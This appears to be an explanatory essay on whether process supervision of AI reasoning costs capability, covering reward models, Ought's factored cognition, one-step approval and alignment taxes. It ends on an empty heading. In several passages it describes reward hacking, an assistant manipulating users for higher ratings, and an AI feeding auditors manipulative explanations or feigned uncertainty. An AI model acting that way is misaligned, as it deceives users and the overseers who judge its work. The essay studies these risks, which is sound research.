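# Does supervising an AI system's reasoning cost capability?

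## What process supervision is and what it could cost

Process supervision trains an AI system by giving feedback on each step it takes to reach a result. Outcome supervision, the usual alternative, gives feedback only on the final result. AI safety researchers have often argued that process supervision is safer, because people can check steps they understand, while a good-looking result can come from a method nobody would approve of. Developers may still decide against it if it makes their systems weaker or more expensive. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they use "process supervision" for several methods and "cost" for several kinds of loss.

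### Marking the answer and marking the working

A school arithmetic problem shows the difference between outcome and process supervision. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a model's solution that reaches the correct answer, 12, through an incorrect step. The first line correctly calculates that three outings at two masks each make six masks a day. The second states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because the final answer is correct, while process supervision passes the first line and fails the second.

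The model here is a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reasoning it writes before its answer, in this case the two lines about masks, is its chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which is a rule that takes the current situation (the problem and the lines written so far) and produces the next action (another line).

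Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. The policy makes many attempts, its actions earn numbers called rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In the standard form, the algorithm judges action $i$ by the expected value of a sum that runs over everything still to come:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots$$

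Here $r_i$ is the reward for action $i$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Under pure outcome supervision, every term is zero except the last. The opening line about the masks then gets credit or blame based only on the final answer, and if that answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show which line contains the mistake. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the solution gets longer.

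A program can compute the outcome reward for the mask problem by comparing the model's answer with 12. A reward from a fixed check, such as matching an answer or running tests on code, is called a verifiable reward. Comparing strings can't catch an error in a reasoning step, such as a day with two days in it, so feedback on steps has to come from people or from a reward model, which is another model that researchers train to score the policy's output.

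Reward models come in two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels for whether each solution reached the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. For their PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. The mask solution would therefore be labeled "correct, correct" for training an ORM and "correct, incorrect" for training a PRM.

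Comparing whole solutions requires combining a PRM's step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gives the opening line about the masks a probability of 0.95 and the muddled line 0.10, the solution scores 0.095. A clean solution with steps at 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.855. Both solutions end in 12, so a perfect ORM would rate them equally.

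The simplest use of such scores is best-of-N, which samples N solutions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Researchers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes what the policy writes. A reward model that selects well among ordinary solutions may still be a poor target for a policy trained to raise its score. Lightman and colleagues studied only selection. They use "process supervision" to mean the labels that the reward model received, and they did not apply reinforcement learning to the model that wrote the solutions.

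Uesato and colleagues measure answers and reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. The mask solution has a correct final answer but counts as a trace error. It also resembles reward hacking, though it is milder. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The same researchers describe a more worrying hypothetical case, in which an assistant trained for user satisfaction nudges its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

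A model can write out its reasoning without being trained by process supervision. All the methods that Uesato and colleagues compared produced written steps, but they differed in what received feedback. The written reasoning also need not match the computation inside the network, most of which is never written out. Monitorability is a separate property. It is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, and it can be higher or lower under either process or outcome supervision.

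### From one trained block to understandable parts

The distinction also applies beyond arithmetic and language models. In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay that places machine learning systems on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from process-based systems, in which people can understand how the task divides into steps and supervise those steps directly, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end on final results.

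Ought's main example is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will do them good or harm. They first make the question precise by specifying what kind of iron, what benefit, and what finding would settle the decision. They then search for papers and check whether each study addresses the question in people like them, is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. They discard any study that fails a check and summarise the rest. If no studies remain, they relax the question and search again. Ought concedes that the procedure is far from great, but uses it to illustrate how someone could believe an answer because each step makes sense on its own terms, without a record of how earlier advice on supplements turned out.

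An outcome-based system for the same job would be a single network that maps questions to answers, which its developers would train as a whole to produce answers that score well. Most real designs fall in between. Ought's example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. It kept the division into search queries, extracts and summaries, but it learned to write whatever queries led to highly rated final answers, with no human examples to imitate. The versions of Ought's business adviser differ instead in how decisions are judged. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, while the outcome-based version learns from the returns afterwards. A compromise lets an opaque predictor of long-term results choose among actions that the supervisor already finds about equally good.

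A system can have parts with sensible names and still be outcome-based. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a component called a dynamics network, which sounds like a model of how the game unfolds. But DeepMind trained all of MuZero's components together to maximise expected reward, so the dynamics network need not represent the game in a way a person could follow. Every neural network is also outcome-based internally, because training sets each weight according to how well the whole network performs. A designer can still choose how large the opaque components are and what signal trains each one.

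### Three proposals with one name

"Process-based" now covers three proposals that restrict different things, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Ought's proposal is about how the system is built. For the masks problem, one component might extract the quantities from the text, another choose the operations and another do the arithmetic, each trained on its own examples. The rule against tuning the components on final answers keeps their roles intact. This limits how much hidden computation happens between two points a person can inspect.

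Machine-learning research mostly uses the term for rewards on written reasoning steps. One network writes the entire solution, and people or a PRM score its lines. The only restriction is that the reward for a line has to depend on the quality of that line. The network may compute anything before it writes the line, and the training algorithm may still add up rewards across later lines, as in the sum above. The reward can still depend on outcomes indirectly. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates intermediate steps might judge the steps themselves or might defer to what they led to. An automatic method can also defer to outcomes, and do so at scale, by scoring a step according to how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. Such a score looks like process supervision because it is attached to a step, but its information comes from outcomes.

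Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, used the name for a different idea, one-step approval. A supervisor judges each action before its consequences are known, and no reward passes back to it from later steps. The clearest account is in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes had misread the idea and worked it out in a long exchange with Karnofsky. The system thinks with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. For a small share of proposals, the supervisors pause the process, evaluate the step without carrying it out, and update the system based only on what it did since the previous step. Otherwise the step goes ahead and the cycle repeats.

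One-step approval does not limit the AI's hidden thinking, although Byrnes had at first assumed that it must. The AI may brainstorm for five hours in ways no human can follow before proposing an email. The restriction is that an action's consequences in the world never affect the training signal. In the sum above, $\gamma$ is zero, and any foresight has to enter through $r_i$, as the supervisor's own forecast of how useful the action will be. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later turned the idea into a training method for language models and other agents.

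On a problem like the masks, one-step approval and rewards for written steps are nearly the same, because a line of arithmetic changes nothing outside the page. In one of their training methods, Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a separate episode, so that no later line affected its reward. The two approaches differ once actions have effects. Suppose the system goes on to order the 12 masks. One-step approval scores the draft order before anyone sends it, and training never uses the delivery or the customer's rating. With step rewards inside ordinary reinforcement learning, the order gets its own score but also gets credit for the scores that follow. An early action that raises later scores therefore gains credit even if it works by spoiling the later evaluation. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues accept step-level rewards but exclude any that depend on observing the action's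 effects.

### Four things a tax can consist of

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, that is, of getting it to behave as people intend. The tax is negative if the safer method also performs better. Leike divides the tax into worse performance, development expense and delay before release. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. A slightly different division is more useful for process supervision.

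The most obvious loss is lower accuracy at equal computing power. If the process-supervised model performs worse than the outcome-supervised model on some capability, the gap is a performance tax, which can appear on one capability and not on another. On school arithmetic, the natural measure is final-answer error, which ignores any improvement in the reasoning. A method that removed every reasoning error but left the answers unchanged would therefore show no gain.

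Step labels also cost more than answer labels. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, an answer label takes between one and four tokens per question, whereas a full worked solution takes hundreds. Lightman and colleagues could check answers by machine, but they hired people to label the steps. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. Before the main phase, each labeller had to work through 30 test problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. Some fields require scarcer skills. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where a program can score a finished layout by its area and power consumption, but feedback on each design decision would require experts in chip layout. Collecting labels also takes time, which accounts for part of Leike's delay. But labels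 are largely a one-off expense that a developer can spread over every later use of the model, and a larger model does not necessarily need more of them.

Extra computing at run time adds a cost to every query. A system that splits a question into ten subtasks may call a model ten times or more, and best-of-N generates N solutions to deliver one. Leike proposes using this extra computing as a common measure of lost performance. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computing at run time to raise its performance from $Z'$ back to $Z$, the tax is T per cent, so having to run best-of-2 on every query is a tax of 100 per cent. The conversion is convenient because it turns benchmark points into money, but it works only where extra computing closes the gap.

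Process supervision could also limit which tasks a system can do at all, because the system learns to take steps that its supervisors recognise as good. If a task calls for steps they can't recognise as good, more labels and more samples may not help. Byrnes expects the tax on one-step approval to be potentially infinite for very advanced systems, meaning that they could do nothing of significance. The community wiki entry *Alignment tax* describes the same extreme for alignment in general, where people must either deploy an unaligned system or forgo the benefits of AI, but says that reality probably falls short of this. School arithmetic can't reveal such a limit because any adult can check every line of a solution, so the evidence has to come from tasks whose steps are hard for supervisors to judge.

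### Why adoption depends on the answer

The question is which of these costs process supervision imposes, how large they are, and whether they grow as tasks get harder. The answer may differ between a system of separate parts, a network with rewards for its written steps, and an agent that needs approval for each step. It also depends on the kind of evidence. Best-of-N comparisons measure how well a reward model selects, but they don't show what happens when a policy trains against that reward model for a long time. Neither these comparisons nor long training runs measure the cost of running a system of separate parts.

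Developers have commercial reasons to care about the size of the tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) states the usual worry that any alignment tax may hold back adoption of alignment methods, because companies are under pressure to deploy their most capable model. Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch to another. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. Even a company without competitors would have some reason to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each month of delay means lost sales.

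Leike argues that a large performance tax might be tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research, because they would not be competing for customers. If the research needed for each new generation of AI would cost 1 per cent of that generation's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise the cost to 11 per cent, which is expensive but affordable. This calculation holds only if extra spending can make up for the lost performance, which would not be possible if there were a ceiling on what the supervised system could achieve.

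## Arguments that supervision must cost capability, and replies

Ought, an advocate of process supervision, provides the most general argument that it must reduce capability. It concedes that developers could almost always get a better score on any one metric by training the whole system end to end. Byrnes and Uesato et al. add arguments about what a supervisor can judge.

### One metric, trained end to end

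A question-answering system might have separate parts for searching, extracting and summarising, each trained to do its own job well. A developer can then adjust all the parts together to raise users' ratings of the final answers. The ratings go up, but the parts no longer keep to their original jobs. The extractor may start to pass on whatever makes users rate the summaries highly, and soon nobody can interpret it in isolation.

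The logic is that of any search under a restriction. Let $A$ be all the systems a developer could build on a given budget, $P$ the ones whose parts keep their understandable roles, and $M$ the metric. Because $P$ lies inside $A$,

$$\max_{s \in A} M(s) \ge \max_{s \in P} M(s).$$

The inequality always holds, but it doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be zero. It also compares the best systems in each set, whereas developers get the systems that their training finds. A search over a larger set can find a worse system, particularly when feedback comes only at the end and makes credit assignment hard. Ought's version partly avoids this problem because the developer starts from a working process-based system and trains it further, and careful optimisation shouldn't lower the metric on the training data.

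A reader commenting on Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* pointed out that a system optimised for the metric alone may misbehave in situations unlike its training. A higher score is a gain in capability only if the metric measures what people want. Uesato and colleagues expect good steps and good scores to go together more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong line of working usually spoils the answer. They also describe a hypothetical assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. If process supervision removes the manipulation and the ratings fall, the users have lost nothing they wanted.

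Ought's evidence that the gap can be large comes from computer vision and language processing, which both switched from more structured systems to end-to-end ones. In 2022, Ought judged the structured systems much worse and knew of no way to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence about tasks that have a benchmark and many examples with known answers. It counts most against Ought's own proposal, a system of separate parts. Rewards for written steps don't restrict what a single network computes between those steps, so the poor results of structured vision systems are weaker evidence against such rewards.

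Habit may also explain part of the difference. Ought believed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

A fair test would take a working process-based system, train it further on the final score, and measure it on new kinds of tasks with a judge that played no part in the training. If the improvement persisted, process supervision had been limiting the original system's performance, whereas if it disappeared, the extra training had only fitted the system to the metric.

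### Tasks with no result to train on

Ought's main reply is that many important tasks have no such metric. Nobody can train a forecaster on the thirty-year effects of a vaccine without waiting thirty years. Ought argues that outcome data are also expensive or impossible to collect for government policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. Developers can much more easily collect data on whether a video holds someone's attention or a short conversation changes their mind. If developers know how to train only on outcomes, Ought expects AI to improve at persuasion faster than at working out what is true.

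People already do some work of this kind without outcome data. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the sediment around them. Iron-bearing minerals in each layer preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when the layer formed, which helps establish its age. No one can go back and check the date, so confidence in it rests on the reasoning.

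The reply succeeds only if results are too slow or expensive to collect, the task divides into short pieces that make sense on their own, and people can demonstrate or judge each piece. Process supervision could then train a system where outcome supervision could not, so it would increase capability on those tasks.

The division into pieces is the least secure of these premises. Ought, which calls the approach "factored cognition", describes the division as the fundamental problem to solve. Ought suggests that the system could work out the division as it goes, since dividing a task is another subtask. But the telescope's engineers had a plan they understood, and nobody has a comparable plan for governing AI. One of Ought's readers similarly worried that people don't know the right processes for these models to follow, and that a fixed procedure might limit the models' creativity.

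Developers can also use outcome supervision without waiting for real outcomes, by asking experts to rate a finished forecast or policy paper. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and how its developers created it. He observes that most real-world evaluation mixes the two. The realistic competitor to Ought's system is therefore one trained on expert ratings of finished work.

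Ought objects that such ratings reward work that seems good, which may differ from work that is good, and that more capable systems will get better at exploiting the difference. Researchers could test this with historical forecasting questions. They could train one forecaster on ratings of its finished reports and another on ratings of its steps, give both only information from before the events, and score them against what happened. If Ought is right, the step-supervised forecaster should score higher on the questions that experts find hardest to judge from a finished report.

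Another of Ought's readers thought that scarce human effort might be better spent on specifying outcomes. This reader expected to predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. It would probably also be easier to search automatically for inputs that break the trained system, and so to guard against them. This argument is reasonable for tasks whose outcomes people can specify, but it doesn't help with the thirty-year forecast. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete metric exists and process feedback otherwise.

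### Two paths that reinforce themselves

Ought thinks the choice between process-based and outcome-based supervision could become hard to reverse, and calls each an attractor. A developer who supervises outcomes tunes the parts of a system together and gets a better score. This makes the parts harder to understand and to supervise separately, so the developer tunes them together again next time. Ought expects strong pressure to eventually treat most digital systems this way, though less if process-based alternatives perform well.

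The process path needs a system that protects its own structure. One component proposes actions and gives reasons for them, and a second weighs their costs and benefits. If the first proposes changing some weights simply because the change improves overall results, the second rejects the proposal because the altered part would no longer have a clear role of its own. Ought admits that this path is harder to stay on than the alternative. The mechanism protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

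The first reader to comment on Ought's post asked why anyone would install such a rule, since the people maintaining the system would be under the same pressure to improve the outcome metric and could leave the rule out. This objection seems right, because the rule can preserve a decision to accept a loss of capability but gives nobody a reason to make that decision.

The same reader suggested an economic reason instead. A company that builds a robotic arm could train a single network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared description of objects. The second design is likely to be much cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training each network, at least while training costs more than running the system. But a shared vision network can be as hard to understand as a specialised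 one. The reader also wasn't sure whether a language model that a company buys and fine-tunes has the safety profile of a process-based system or an outcome-based one.

Karnofsky was less certain than Ought that AI development would move toward training on outcomes. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he wrote that training on outcomes seems "abstractly more 'powerful'" and would probably be a big part of training the most powerful systems, but that this wasn't assured. His evidence was that training on the outcomes of long episodes was still unwieldy and that the most capable models had received little of it. That evidence is now out of date, because developers routinely train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, at least on tasks where a program can check the result.

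Ought would be content if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimisation, by the time AI transforms the economy. It also predicts that trouble with early advanced systems would lead people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that these were good enough by then. Hospitals or governments choosing a process-based system despite its lower score would support this prediction. The prediction would look doubtful if developers who started with separately supervised parts kept abandoning them for end-to-end training even after serious failures.

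### What an auditor can recognise

Byrnes's argument is about one-step approval. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* he imagines two companies, one that insists on this method and one that lets its staff do whatever makes the most powerful AI. Byrnes thought in 2023 that the second company's AI might be no more powerful than the first's, or even worse, because the systems of the time weren't great at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. His forecast of a potentially infinite tax is for AI capable enough to transform the world.

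Byrnes assumes in this forecast that the AI uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and a learned model of the world predicts the results of those actions. He places this design in the same broad category as how a human brain learns during its lifetime, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to AI built from language models. He also assumes that the supervision works as intended, so the loss of capability he describes would be in addition to any safety failure.

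Byrnes compares the supervised AI to someone who sincerely believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. This person cares about the recipient's reaction only to the extent that the boss can foresee it and has an opinion about it. Byrnes argues that an employee who doesn't care about the company is the wrong comparison, because even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss.

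Byrnes argues that training favours the proposal that looks best to the auditor. That proposal helps the project only if the auditor can tell useful proposals from useless ones. On ambitious projects, he says, the auditor often can't, so the project stalls.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the auditor's accuracy. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ to the project and $\hat V(a)$ the auditor's estimate of it, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The system picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate, while the best action is $a^*$. Since $\hat V(a^*) \le \hat V(\hat a)$,

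$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \le \big(\hat V(a^*) + \varepsilon\big) - \big(\hat V(\hat a) - \varepsilon\big) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

An accurate auditor therefore reduces capability only slightly at each step, although small losses can add up over a long project. A very large loss requires large errors, and Byrnes gives three reasons to expect them.

The auditor may not know enough about the project to judge the AI's proposals. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The auditor can't tell whether this is an excellent idea without knowing a lot about metallurgy and this design. Confirming that the email is reasonable isn't enough either. The AI doesn't care about the aeroplane, so the auditor has to be able to pick this proposal out of perhaps a million similar ones as the one that moves the project forward.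 Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the auditor ran it herself, unless the audit comes close to redoing all the work so far.

Suppose a project has $n$ steps that each take the same amount of work, supervisors audit a random share $f$ of them, and auditing a step means redoing everything up to and including it. The average audit then takes as much work as $(n+1)/2$ steps, so auditing increases the project's total work by a fraction $f(n+1)/2$. Auditing one step in a thousand adds about 50 per cent to the work of a 1,000-step project but multiplies the work of a 10,000-step project by about six. This is bad for long projects, but it adds work rather than imposing a limit. Developers would need to do the extra work only on the projects they used for training, though some of it might need scarce human experts.

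The AI could also supply the missing context by explaining each proposal. Byrnes expects it to do so, since clear explanations would get better scores. But he expects the explanations to become more elaborate over time and turn into subtle manipulation, or into disinformation where the auditor can't check the facts. Explanations therefore help only as far as someone can verify them.

His picture of a million similar proposals depends heavily on how he assumes the AI learns. A system that learned mainly from reward would have little reason to suggest sensible emails until auditors had picked them out. A language model has already learned from human writing what engineers tend to ask suppliers, so the auditor may only have to choose among a few plausible options. A reader of Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* made the general point that "just supervise its proposed plans"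 could work very differently depending on where an AI gets its abilities. Karnofsky thought AI could become transformative even if the vast bulk of its training were still learning to predict human-made data, with additions such as longer memory and the ability to delegate tasks to copies of itself. Byrnes is highly sceptical that this kind of training could produce transformative AI.

Byrnes's next reason is that when an AI proposes to gather information, an auditor cannot see whether it is really unsure. In the example, an AI is working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses and proposes to buy the official safety standard, ANSI Z136.1, for 225 dollars. The AI may already know the rule and have learned that this kind of request scores well. The auditor can ask whether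 she would be unsure herself, but she and the AI know different things. The AI remembers the whole project, while she has more time to examine this step and a lifetime of experience.

One unnecessary purchase would waste only 225 dollars. The loss is more serious when the AI needs a fact that looks irrelevant to the auditor and has learned not to ask for it. Byrnes concludes that approval can train the AI to make requests that look helpful to the auditor, but not to make requests because they resolve its own confusion. He accepts that good enough interpretability, meaning methods for reading the information a network holds from its internal workings, would solve the problem, because developers could then reward honest reports of uncertainty. To test how much the problem matters in practice, researchers could give an AI projects with some facts removed and see whether approval training teaches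 it to ask for the facts it lacks or for ones that merely seem relevant.

The last reason is that supervisors may penalize good actions they can't understand in advance. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Byrnes quotes expert players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in AlphaGo's style. An auditor with the same training might have marked Move 37 down, and AlphaGo would then have learned not to play it.

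A supervisor could start to approve strange moves because the program kept winning with them. But results would then influence training again through the supervisor, which one-step approval is meant to prevent. A better option is to give the supervisor tools to explore what might follow a move before judging it. Byrnes agrees that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the loss of capability, though he doubts they would eliminate it. He also grants that people may want this restriction despite the lost capability, because an AI that acts only for reasons its supervisors can follow is easier to control.

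The three reasons make a strong case that there is a limit to what one-step approval can achieve, but a weaker case that the limit is low. An AI restricted to actions that a careful expert with good tools would recognise as useful might still do a great deal if it worked faster or more cheaply than the expert. Byrnes said he was "pretty concerned" that his complaints had good counter-arguments he hadn't tried hard enough to find. His argument would be stronger if one-step approval fell further behind ordinary reinforcement learning as projects got longer, even with generous audits, and weaker if the gap stayed small or closed when auditors got better tools.

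Byrnes is also sceptical that a system like Ought's can get much useful work done if each step allows only a little opaque thinking, though he would then stop worrying that the AI will form a dangerous plan. Systems that solved hard problems by combining many small, understandable steps would be evidence against his scepticism about useful work.

### Supervisors who understand less than the system

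Uesato and colleagues make an argument that applies to rewards for written steps as well as to approval of actions. Supervisors have to understand a task to demonstrate or select good steps, whereas outcome supervision only requires them to recognise a good result. Process supervision will therefore be at a disadvantage on any tasks where people can recognise good results but not the steps that lead to them.

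When a program designs chip layouts, for example, measurements of the finished layout can guide it towards better designs even if nobody can explain why one arrangement beats another. Hiring experts to judge each decision works only if they know which decisions are good. If the best layouts depend on principles that no expert has discovered, training on more expert judgments will teach the system the experts' habits, including their mistakes.

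The argument is sound for tasks like this, but it doesn't show how common they are. It is also weaker when supervisors only have to judge steps, because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. The need for understanding also has a benefit, since, as Uesato and colleagues note, process feedback selects for steps people can follow, while outcome feedback may produce strategies that are hard to understand if those are the easiest way to a good score. Supervisors who learn from the steps they review might become better at judging later ones.

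Uesato and colleagues conclude that process supervision can compete in general only if people's understanding improves. They suggest working with experts, training supervisors, giving them better tools, and using AI assistance such as amplification or debate. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing these to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. An auditor looking at the bolt supplier's email could have one assistant search the design history for anything that depends on the tempering temperature, and another argue that the question is a waste of time.

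Karnofsky describes a related check in which developers would train "AI watchdogs" to make the best case they can that another AI is dangerous. Human judges would investigate a random sample of these criticisms in depth, and training would reward the important and correct ones and penalise the spurious ones. He proposed this as a safety measure, but it could also reveal weak steps in an aeroplane design. He also thinks companies might invest in task decomposition, debate and AI supervisors for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, in which case not all of their cost would be an alignment tax.

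Giving auditors assistants moves the difficulty to training the assistants. If developers reward an assistant when its advice leads to successful projects, the auditor's approval will indirectly depend on outcomes, and some of the incentives that process supervision was supposed to remove may return. If they instead supervise the assistant's own steps, they need people who understand those steps. That approach works only if hard judgements break down into easier ones, which Ought must also assume for its long tasks.

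Karnofsky can accept a ceiling more easily than Byrnes can, because he is hoping for safe AI at roughly human level. Many such systems could do alignment research and monitor other AI without needing to make moves that no person can understand. The ceiling therefore matters less for those uses, but that doesn't make a supervised system competitive with one that exceeds human ability.

Chip design would be a good place to measure the remaining loss of capability, because programs can score the finished layouts independently. Researchers could train one system on area and power consumption, a second on experts' judgements of each decision, and a third on judgements by the same experts with AI assistance. If assistance closed most of the performance gap between the first two systems, process supervision here would mainly mean paying for better judging. A gap that remained however much the researchers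 spent on assistance would be the kind of ceiling Byrnes predicts.

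## Mathematical results on step rewards and outcome rewards

Most of the losses in those arguments come from supervisors who misjudge steps. Accurate feedback on steps should help, because it gives the training algorithm more information about each attempt. Theorists have worked out how much that information can help, and when a step reward leaves the best strategy unchanged.

### What a failed attempt reveals

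Suppose a model writes a 20-step solution and gets the wrong answer. The label "wrong" shows only that there is an error somewhere. A step label that identifies the first error picks out one of 20 possibilities, which adds at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The step label adds the full 4.3 bits only if the first error is equally likely to be at any step. If the model usually makes its first error in the second step, the step label adds less.

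Outcome labels carry the least information on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem half the time, each label carries one bit. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average falls to about 0.011 bits per label, because "wrong" is almost certain in advance. Identifying the first mistake can still provide as much as 4.3 more bits for each of the 999 failures. Bits measure how far a label narrows the possibilities, so a model doesn't necessarily learn hundreds of times faster from step labels.

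Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that outcome rewards penalise every step of a wrong attempt equally, so a mistake in step 13 also counts against the twelve good steps before it. This averages out over many attempts, because good early steps are more common in successful ones. But if every attempt fails, the rewards don't distinguish between them. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently, completes 20 steps without error in 12 per cent of attempts, and 200 steps in less than one in a billion.

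According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), badly specified step rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, training on outcomes doesn't need far more data than training on step rewards, even though the problem of credit assignment seems to imply that it does. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones. Process-supervised data includes the reward for each step, while outcome-supervised data includes only the total reward for each attempt.

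Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. It uses half the attempts to fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards on the other half and hands them to any algorithm designed for step-labelled data. The theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be about a new policy $\pi$:

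$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, $\hat J(\pi)$ is the total that the fitted rewards predict, $H$ is the number of steps, and $n$ is the number of recorded attempts. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. If $C$ stays the same, keeping the same bound on tasks twice as long takes eight times as much data. The data needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth, where each additional step might double the data.

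The remaining quantity, $C$, measures coverage, which is how well the recorded attempts represent what the new policy would do. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the recorded attempts chose by coin flip, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy's complete path makes up only one in 1,048,576 of the recorded attempts, so a guarantee that depended on complete paths would be useless. But if the task passes through the same 20 situations whichever options are chosen, each option appears in half the data at every step, and $C$ is only 2. Jia and colleagues showed that this step-by-step coverage is enough for outcome supervision, as it was already known to be for process supervision.

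That is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the recorded totals but not under a new policy. A small example shows why they can't do much harm. Suppose every solution opens with either algebra or a diagram, arrives at the same equation, and ends with either factoring or a formula. If the fitted reward for the algebra opening is 0.3 too high, the rewards for both endings must be 0.3 too low to match the totals of the algebra solutions. The totals for the diagram solutions would then be 0.3 too low, unless the reward for the diagram opening is also 0.3 too high. With that adjustment, every complete solution has the right total, so the errors can't affect comparisons between policies.

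The general proof also relies on the fact that what happens after an attempt reaches a state doesn't depend on how it got there. Errors before the state therefore can't systematically offset errors after it. If the earlier errors varied a lot, the total errors would too, and this would have shown up in the fit. States where the earlier errors vary a lot must therefore be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there.

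Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use rather than the information in the labels. This conclusion is less secure for language models. It depends on different openings leading to the same state, but a language model's state is usually everything written so far. Two solutions that have both worked out "six masks a day" in different words therefore never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token counts as an action, step-by-step coverage is essentially the same as coverage of complete paths. The guarantee may then be too weak to be useful under either kind of supervision. A network that treats the two mask solutions as equivalent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

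### Longer tasks, locks and exploration

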